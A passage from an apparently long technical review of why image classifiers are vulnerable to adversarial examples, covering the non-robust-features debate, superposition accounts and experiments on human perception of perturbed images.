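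Salvatore and colleagues also call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, because both require good behaviour over a space of inputs too large to test. They argue that if a decade of work hasn't achieved this for classifying small images, it may be even harder for systems that must respect human values across all possible text and images. The comparison is an analogy, since the experiments measured only how networks match images to classes or captions. The researchers also expect that a vast number of gibberish sequences would make a language model predict any given next word with high probability, but they did not test this.

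## Do the perturbations carry patterns that predict the label?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of the directions in which adversarial perturbations move an image carry information about the class. Under the geometric explanations, these directions have little to do with what the image shows. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't use but that help a classifier label new images correctly. Ordinary training favours any pattern that improves accuracy, so networks come to rely on these too, and an attacker can change a prediction by altering them. If they are right, fixing flaws such as overfitting would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

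### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry something looks. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$$

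In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if this still holds after the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its link to the label.

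For a linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the left side of the second condition is simply

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] - \epsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.4, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The first measures a direction in which images have a standard deviation of 5, so weights of length 0.2 give it a variance of one. Its usefulness under attack is 0.3. The second measures a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it needs weights of length 10, and its usefulness under attack is −4.6.

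Tanay and Griffin also attributed adversarial examples to directions in which images hardly vary, but in their account these directions add almost nothing to accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case in which such directions do improve accuracy. In this case, the two classes have bell-shaped distributions with opposite averages and the same spread, and the most accurate classifier weights each input value by its average divided by its variance.

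For example, say the first input value averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights are then 1 and 20. A classifier that uses both values is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses only the first. But an L2 perturbation of 0.5 cuts the accuracy of the classifier that uses both to about 1%, and the accuracy of the other to 69%.

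For a slightly simplified version of this problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs recomputed as the model changes) learns the correct averages but overestimates the variances. A true variance of $\sigma^2$ becomes

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the second value's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.14, but the first value's only from 1 to 1.19. The second value therefore loses most of its influence, and the classifier gets 91% right on ordinary inputs and 63% under attack. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves a related result for ReLU networks on certain tasks, where ordinary training produces non-robust features and adversarial training can make them robust.

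### A training set with only robust features

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They couldn't list these features, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. For each training image, they picked another at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its activations in the network's last hidden layer close to the original's. They gave the altered image the original's label. The features that the robust network uses should then match the label, while any others come from the random starting image and are unrelated to the label.

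They made a second set the same way, using an ordinary ResNet-50, then trained new networks on each set without perturbing the images during training. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an attack.

| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
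| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training does. Part of the shortfall came from differences between the filtered images and real ones. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the network classified 62.5% of the filtered test images correctly and about 48% of the originals. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the filtered images weren't simply encoding the weights of the ResNet-50.

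Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the procedure and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a stronger test. Robust accuracy was about 19% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original result, and 12.4% in one comparison at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They concluded that filtering the data isn't enough for reliable robustness. Some of the drop from 19% to 12.4% is expected, because the L-infinity budget permits perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.87.

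### Learning from the wrong labels

The better-known experiment does the reverse and is designed to leave only non-robust features connected to the label. Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target class, such as "frog". They ran 100 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary ResNet-50 label the image "frog", then stored the altered image with that label. A person would still clearly see a dog with the wrong label. The researchers did this for the whole training set, trained a new network from scratch on the result, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

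In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". They also ran the experiment with a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine groups.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
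| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes that make up its nine groups are dogs. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks trained on the CIFAR-10 versions scored 55% with random targets and 44% with the next class, so the result doesn't depend on one set of test images.

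The networks can only have learned this from the perturbations. Suppose real frog photographs contain a faint texture that the first network uses as evidence for "frog". The attack adds that texture to a photograph of a dog, and the new network learns to connect it with the label "frog". The new network then labels real frog photographs correctly because they contain the same texture. If the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network that was unrelated to real frogs, the new network would have learned a rule that didn't help it recognize them.

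The next-class version is a more demanding test because the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would label every dog in the test set a frog. Yet the new network classified 43.7% of test images correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built the same kind of training set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions such small perturbations seldom change. A new network trained on that set classified 5.8% of test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. The perturbations lacked strong patterns from the target class, so the network learned the visible but wrong association.

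### Why perturbations would transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the data, two networks trained on the same kind of images should learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that alters them should fool both networks. This fits the finding that networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share adversarial examples. It may also explain universal perturbations, since a pattern that predicts a class should have a similar effect in many images.

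Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on the normal test set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Targeted attacks gave a similar pattern. But five architectures are a small sample, and those most like a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

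### Did information leak in another way?

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper and a reply. Two comments proposed other ways a network could learn from the relabelled images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that robust features also helped. With random targets, an image's visible content is unrelated to its new label before the attack. But an attack towards "frog" may make the image very slightly greener, and a classifier could learn from even a weak connection between green and "frog" across a whole training set. To measure this, Goh trained a new linear classifier using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the normal test set after training on the random-target images, but 6.8% after training on the next-class images.

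The first figure is a lower bound, since a robust deep network might extract more. Goh compares it with 88%, but that is the original paper's result on Restricted ImageNet, and its CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%. Leakage therefore accounts for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance. The next-class result is more secure because the robust features in that version make the network do worse than chance.

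Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, used it to label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes as digits. A new network trained on the clothes with these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

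Wallace explains the result as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how that network works. The dimpled manifold model offers a similar explanation in geometric terms. The relabelled images lie just past the first network's decision boundary, and a new network that fits them may learn a similar boundary.

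In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the experiments but said the results supported the original claim. The new network can have a different architecture from the first, so it copies the first network's use of certain features, not its weights. Those features would not help on the test set unless they predicted the correct labels there. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes learns a crude rule that is often right.

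### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network without giving a new one anything useful to learn. He trained ten more ResNet-18s for the same task and looked for a perturbation that minimised

$$L(f, x, y') + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $y'$ the target class, $y$ the true class and the $f_i$ the other ten networks. The first term makes $f$ choose the target. The second keeps the other networks on the right answer, which should prevent the search from using any pattern that they all rely on. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

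| Measurement | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network matches the correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network matches the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Some adversarial examples therefore depend on the peculiarities of a single network. They don't transfer, and a new network can't learn the true classes from them. Nakkiran concluded that ordinary PGD finds features but that "bugs", his word for these peculiarities, are abundant too. However, the second term also strengthens the evidence for the true class, so his perturbations may contain useful patterns that favour the original label. This would also help a new network learn the visible, wrong association.

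In the ordinary PGD column, the new network followed the next-class labels more often than the correct ones, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks and budgets, so the set-up seems to affect how strongly a new network relies on the faint patterns. With an L2 budget of 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran reported 33.2% for the correct labels and 27.3% for the next class under ordinary PGD.

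He also built a dataset without any non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. After a single epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust.

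Real datasets contain wrong labels too. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found them in MNIST and CIFAR and identified them as one cause of vulnerability. But removing them didn't make networks robust, so overfitting to wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is solely responsible. They also used Nakkiran's construction to answer Wallace. The first network predicts the assigned labels for those images too, but training on them doesn't reproduce that network's behaviour on normal images. Labels that match a trained network's predictions are therefore not enough to make mislabelled images informative.

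After this exchange, the next-class experiment still supports the conclusion that PGD perturbations made against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network contain patterns that predict the class of new photographs. Leakage of the robust features Goh tested doesn't explain this result. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, goes further and calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" that the features behind this sensitivity are not just the result of overfitting. That claim is too strong for all adversarial examples, given Nakkiran's counterexamples.

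The experiment also doesn't measure how much of a perturbation's effect is due to the useful patterns. A new network can learn from a weak signal that appears in thousands of training images, so each perturbation might contain a little useful information and still flip the prediction mainly for another reason. It is unclear what the patterns look like, or how robust a network would be if it used none of them.

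Nakkiran pointed out that, by symmetry, someone who perturbs the training images but leaves their correct labels in place can make the resulting network give shifted answers. Based on the figures from Ilyas and colleagues, an L2 change of 0.5 per image would make the network shift its answers 43.7% of the time, labeling dogs as "deer" and so on through the classes.

### Features that work for only one kind of training

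Li and colleagues questioned whether a feature should count as useful if it helps only networks trained with labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the activation-matching method, then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used only the images, and trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), fill in hidden patches, or remove noise (diffusion models). To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

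The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set, although training with labels still worked well on the non-robust set. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

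This does limit the feature account of transfer, and transfer should depend on how a network learned as well as on the data. But it doesn't show that the patterns fail to predict the label. In the non-robust set, an image's visible content comes from a randomly chosen picture and is unrelated to its label. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern over the visible object. Filling in patches, for instance, mostly requires getting the large, visible structures right. If the representation loses the pattern, the linear classifier can't use it to predict the label.

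### Patterns too fine to notice

Fine detail is one place to look for such patterns. Filters can separate an image into low frequencies, which are broad changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies, which are fine textures and sharp edges. ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the highest frequencies look plain grey to people, but networks trained and tested on them still reach 50% accuracy on 1,000 classes. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this result as further evidence that models use patterns that mean nothing to people. The experiment involves no attack and no labels from another network, so leakage and distillation can't explain the result.

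That result shows the information exists, but not that networks trained on normal photographs use it. Tests with added patterns of a single frequency suggest they do. An ordinary network was robust to low-frequency patterns but made errors with medium- and high-frequency ones. Adversarial training made networks more robust to medium and high frequencies but less robust to low ones. It reduced accuracy on images with fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

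The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a more direct link between attacks and accuracy. Researchers collected many minimal perturbations and found the main directions along which they lie. When they kept only these directions in the test images, the network's accuracy barely changed. In this case, the network relies on the same directions to classify ordinary images that attacks exploit.

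However, high-frequency patterns and non-robust features are different things. Goh measured the usefulness and robustness of linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The high-frequency features were less robust than the others but also less useful, and no single feature stood out as both useful and non-robust. He could build a useful, non-robust feature by adding many weak, fragile ones, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

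But Goh could also build a useful non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing. The mixture still meets the formal definition. Such mixtures can't explain the next-class experiment, because the attack would alter only the useless part, and the new network would associate the useful part with the wrong class. Goh left open how to define non-robust features in a way that separates the two cases. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) likewise argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled inside trained networks.

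Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that a perturbation activates a mixture of many features, all genuinely useful, that overlap inside the network, and that this is why a new network can learn from it. They offer this as an explanation of the relabelling result but don't repeat the experiment to test it. Stevinson and colleagues describe their work on overlapping features as complementing the data-based account, which they say makes few quantitative predictions about what a successful attack will look like.

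## Does storing many features in few dimensions make networks vulnerable?

Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of activations, one number per neuron. Researchers who study these activations usually define a feature as a property of the input, such as "has fur", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, but it can store them along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Since 2022, several researchers have argued that attackers exploit this overlap.

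### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activations are a point in a plane, and it must store three features. The directions overlap least if they are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To store the values $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer adds up the directions, each multiplied by its value, which gives $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

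$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the correct value, and the second is interference from the other features. Here the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so all three values are correct. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together.

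In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrower layer and reconstruct it, and superposition appeared when each feature was usually zero. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so interference between them is small and the network can filter most of it out. An attacker can instead change many features slightly, choosing the signs so that all the interference pushes the network's estimate of one feature in the same direction.

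With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the dot product of two feature directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.2. One active feature with the value 1 then shifts another's reading by about 0.2. But an attacker who changes the other 99 features by 0.05 each can shift that reading by $99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 1$, as if an absent feature were fully present. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.5, and changing only the feature itself by 0.5 would shift its reading by only 0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that vulnerability in the 2022 toy model more than tripled as superposition formed.

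### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that superposition contributes to adversarial examples and may be their main cause. As evidence, they offer a theoretical argument, two experiments on toy models and one on ResNet18, an image classifier.

In theory, superposition could explain much of what researchers already know about adversarial examples. Perturbations would look like noise because they alter many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy because it reduces overlap, so the network can store fewer features. Other theories explain many of the same facts, so we can't tell from this argument which is right.

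The toy models compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. To vary superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which features were active anywhere from all of the time to a tenth of the time. They measured it as features per dimension,

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared weights. A stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1 and a discarded one has a length near 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features.

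Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. The trend dipped once, where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Within such a pair, interference from a positive feature is always negative, so the ReLU removes it. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis expected this to make the models with more features per dimension look less vulnerable than they were.

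The second toy experiment tested how adversarial training affects superposition. At any given sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The resulting models were often even more robust than expected from that number, which suggests that the arrangement of the features also matters.

Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier, so only the second kind of experiment was possible for ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ImageNet networks that had been trained against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The approximations were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a robust network's activations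 may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to approximate whether or not its features overlap.

They also counted active features in the sparse autoencoders. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD figure fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once. But the one-step attack evidently works without such an increase at that stage, and the larger count under PGD could be a side effect of pushing the network into an unusual state.

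### Predicting the attack from the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they knew every feature. Each class has its own block of input numbers, mostly zeros, and the correct answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_e$ to get $m$ activations, then computes a logit for each of $k$ classes as $z_c = w_c \cdot W_e x$. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ must overlap.

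To turn class $s$ into class $t$, an attacker has to raise $z_t - z_s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\,\delta = \delta \cdot W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

For a fixed L2 norm, a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best perturbation is

$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\|W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\|_2}$$

The trained networks mapped the inputs for class $c$ into the narrow layer along roughly the same direction $w_c$ that they used to read out that class. The best attack therefore changes those inputs in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$.

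Suppose $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, and the attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If $w_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$, the formula gives 0 for class 3, so the attack does not change that class's inputs. If $w_3 = (0.71, -0.71)$, the formula gives −1.41 for class 3, compared with −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2. The attack then changes the inputs of class 3 the most, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target.

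PGD's perturbations matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Stevinson and colleagues also tried Square Attack, which uses the network's scores but no gradients. On the largest networks, with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, its similarity was 0.55. The close match for PGD is weak evidence about superposition because the formula gives the best direction for any linear network, including one whose features don't overlap, and a gradient attack should find it either way. Shi and colleagues make the same point about the formula.

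Removing the overlap is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave every class its own dimension, the networks stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any budget they tried. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. They then kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, with these results for robust accuracy:

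| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy also counts ordinary mistakes, which may be why the figures for one class per dimension are below 100%. Adding classes gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for, so overlap may not explain the whole decline. In a further test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

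These results support the paper's claim that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples. They don't show that it is necessary, and Stevinson and colleagues say so. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s was easy to fool, even though it needs only one score and so has no overlapping class directions. The toy task is also unusual because its correct rule is linear, so a network with enough dimensions can represent that rule exactly, whereas extra dimensions don't give a network the correct rule for photographs.

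### Why similar networks would share adversarial examples

The best perturbation depends only on the dot products between feature directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change these dot products. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks. If the arrangements differ in other ways, changes that add up in one network can cancel in the other.

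To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together. When all inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

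This adds to the explanation based on non-robust features, in which perturbations transfer because networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. In the toy task, all the networks had to use the same inputs as evidence for the same classes, but transfer still ranged from 5% to 98%. Perturbations transferred well only when the networks also stored their shared features in similar arrangements.

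Image classifiers can share class arrangements too. Vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches) trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting points placed the classes similarly, for example putting cats near dogs. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the shared arrangement disappeared. The classes were then about equally far apart, and their order differed each time. If shared class arrangements are the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer less well between these more accurate networks. The transfer rates above come from the toy task, so they don't test this prediction.

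### What happens in image classifiers

For the main test on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the class scores (logits) of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they used the class directions to predict how the other eight classes' scores would change, then compared these predictions with the changes implied by the network's input gradients. In one attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

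The table shows results for perturbations of up to 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class directions. The last column comes from a separate evaluation with nearly the same clean accuracies.

| Dimensions for 10 classes | Overlap | Correlation, predicted and observed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 11.5% |
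| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 13.8% |

The narrowest layer made the transformer much less accurate, but this doesn't explain the high correlation. A ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional layer kept a clean accuracy of 94.5% and still had a correlation of 0.80.

Part of the high correlation follows from having only two dimensions. To raise the target class above the original one, an attack normally has to move the activations within 90 degrees of the predicted direction. If the direction were random within that range and the classes were spread evenly around a circle, the correlation would average about 0.6. The observed 0.89 is well above that, so the class directions do seem to shape these attacks, but less than one would think from the 0.89 alone.

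The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that this overlap causes the vulnerability, because accuracy under attack barely changed even though overlap fell by a factor of five. Stevinson and colleagues also found that accuracy on images with blur, noise and weather effects rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. They argue that limited capacity alone therefore doesn't explain vulnerability to attack. By the same reasoning, vulnerability doesn't depend much on the overlap between class directions either. However, the attack fooled every network on most images, so a weaker one might reveal a difference.

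Ordinary classifiers lack even the added ten-dimensional layer. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without it, and these had 384 dimensions, ample room for ten classes. With the same penalty on large weights as in the main tests, the correlation was 0.14, so the predicted pattern accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the other classes' scores. A penalty 20 times as strong confined most of the variation in the activations to six dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79.

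Superposition could still matter more in ordinary networks than these figures suggest. An ImageNet ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, so its class directions must overlap. Earlier layers may also store many features that don't correspond to classes, and an attack could exploit their overlap without leaving a pattern in the final scores. Testing this requires identifying those features. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled experiments link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

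### Do robust networks have less superposition?

Adversarial training reduced overlap in Gorton and Lewis's toy models, so if overlap makes networks vulnerable, this might be how the training works. Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* to argue that overlap falls because adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. He made 30 of the 100 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained model discarded exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100.

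The experiment's design made this outcome likely. When features are active a tenth of the time, a typical input contains about three strong features and has a length of about 10. The attack budget is 1, a tenth of that length, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can easily create or erase weak features, and the model loses little by ignoring them. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "weak", a simplification that Elimadi acknowledges.

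Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer, computed each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and defined the number of effective features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activation and the other three for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

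Adversarial training increased the number of effective features up to twofold on two-class problems, but could reduce it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Networks with a single hidden layer lost features when that layer had 8 units and gained them when it had 512. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the deep layers increased up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues concluded that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those with little capacity have to drop some.

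This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in a ResNet18, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But the two groups measured different things, and neither measured overlap directly. A robust network could store more features with less harmful interference, for example by placing them in opposite pairs. Bereska and colleagues also caution that their number depends on the quality of the sparse autoencoder and is not a literal count of features. They suggest testing for cause and effect by limiting superposition through a network's architecture and measuring how its robustness changes.

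## Do the same perturbations affect human vision?

Pal and colleagues cited human vision as evidence that a robust classifier for photographs can exist. Their argument holds if people are immune to adversarial perturbations, and engineers then have a working example to study. If the perturbations partly affect people, human vision is weaker evidence, because people differ from networks only in degree.

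A perturbation could affect people in three ways. They might notice it, it might bias their choices, or it might make them misidentify the object. The evidence for each effect is different, though discussions often conflate them. Good evidence shows that changing pixel values by as little as 2 levels out of 255 can slightly bias people's choices. The clearest cases of misidentification involve much larger changes, and it is debatable whether the people in those experiments were making a mistake.

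### Noticing the change

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied a monkey's brain and also tested whether people could detect perturbations. They showed 50 people two images in a row, each for a tenth of a second, and asked whether the images were completely identical. When the images differed by a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same people scored 97.4% on check trials with two different photographs, so they were paying attention.

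If spread evenly across the image, such a perturbation would change each pixel value by less than one level. Someone with more time and both images side by side might be better at noticing the difference, and larger perturbations can be plainly visible.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

With unlimited time, people classify ordinary photographs almost perfectly, so a weak influence on their judgement is hard to measure. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns. The 38 participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers intended the perturbations to be noticeable and changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. They computed the perturbations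 using ten networks at once, each behind a filter that imitates how the eye blurs everything away from the centre of gaze.

The control images used the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright version succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports the same data, puts the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

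People could be making more mistakes because the upright pattern hides useful details. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which both answer choices were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target class more than half the time in all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations pushed them towards a particular answer. The bias was significant for quick answers but not for the slowest third.

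Typical images from the experiment did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain's many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, might correct the error. Or people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that a network without feedback can't produce. But when Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people an untimed version of the cat-and-dog test, the participants made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concluded that hidden details may account for some of the original effect.

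### Guessing the machine's answer

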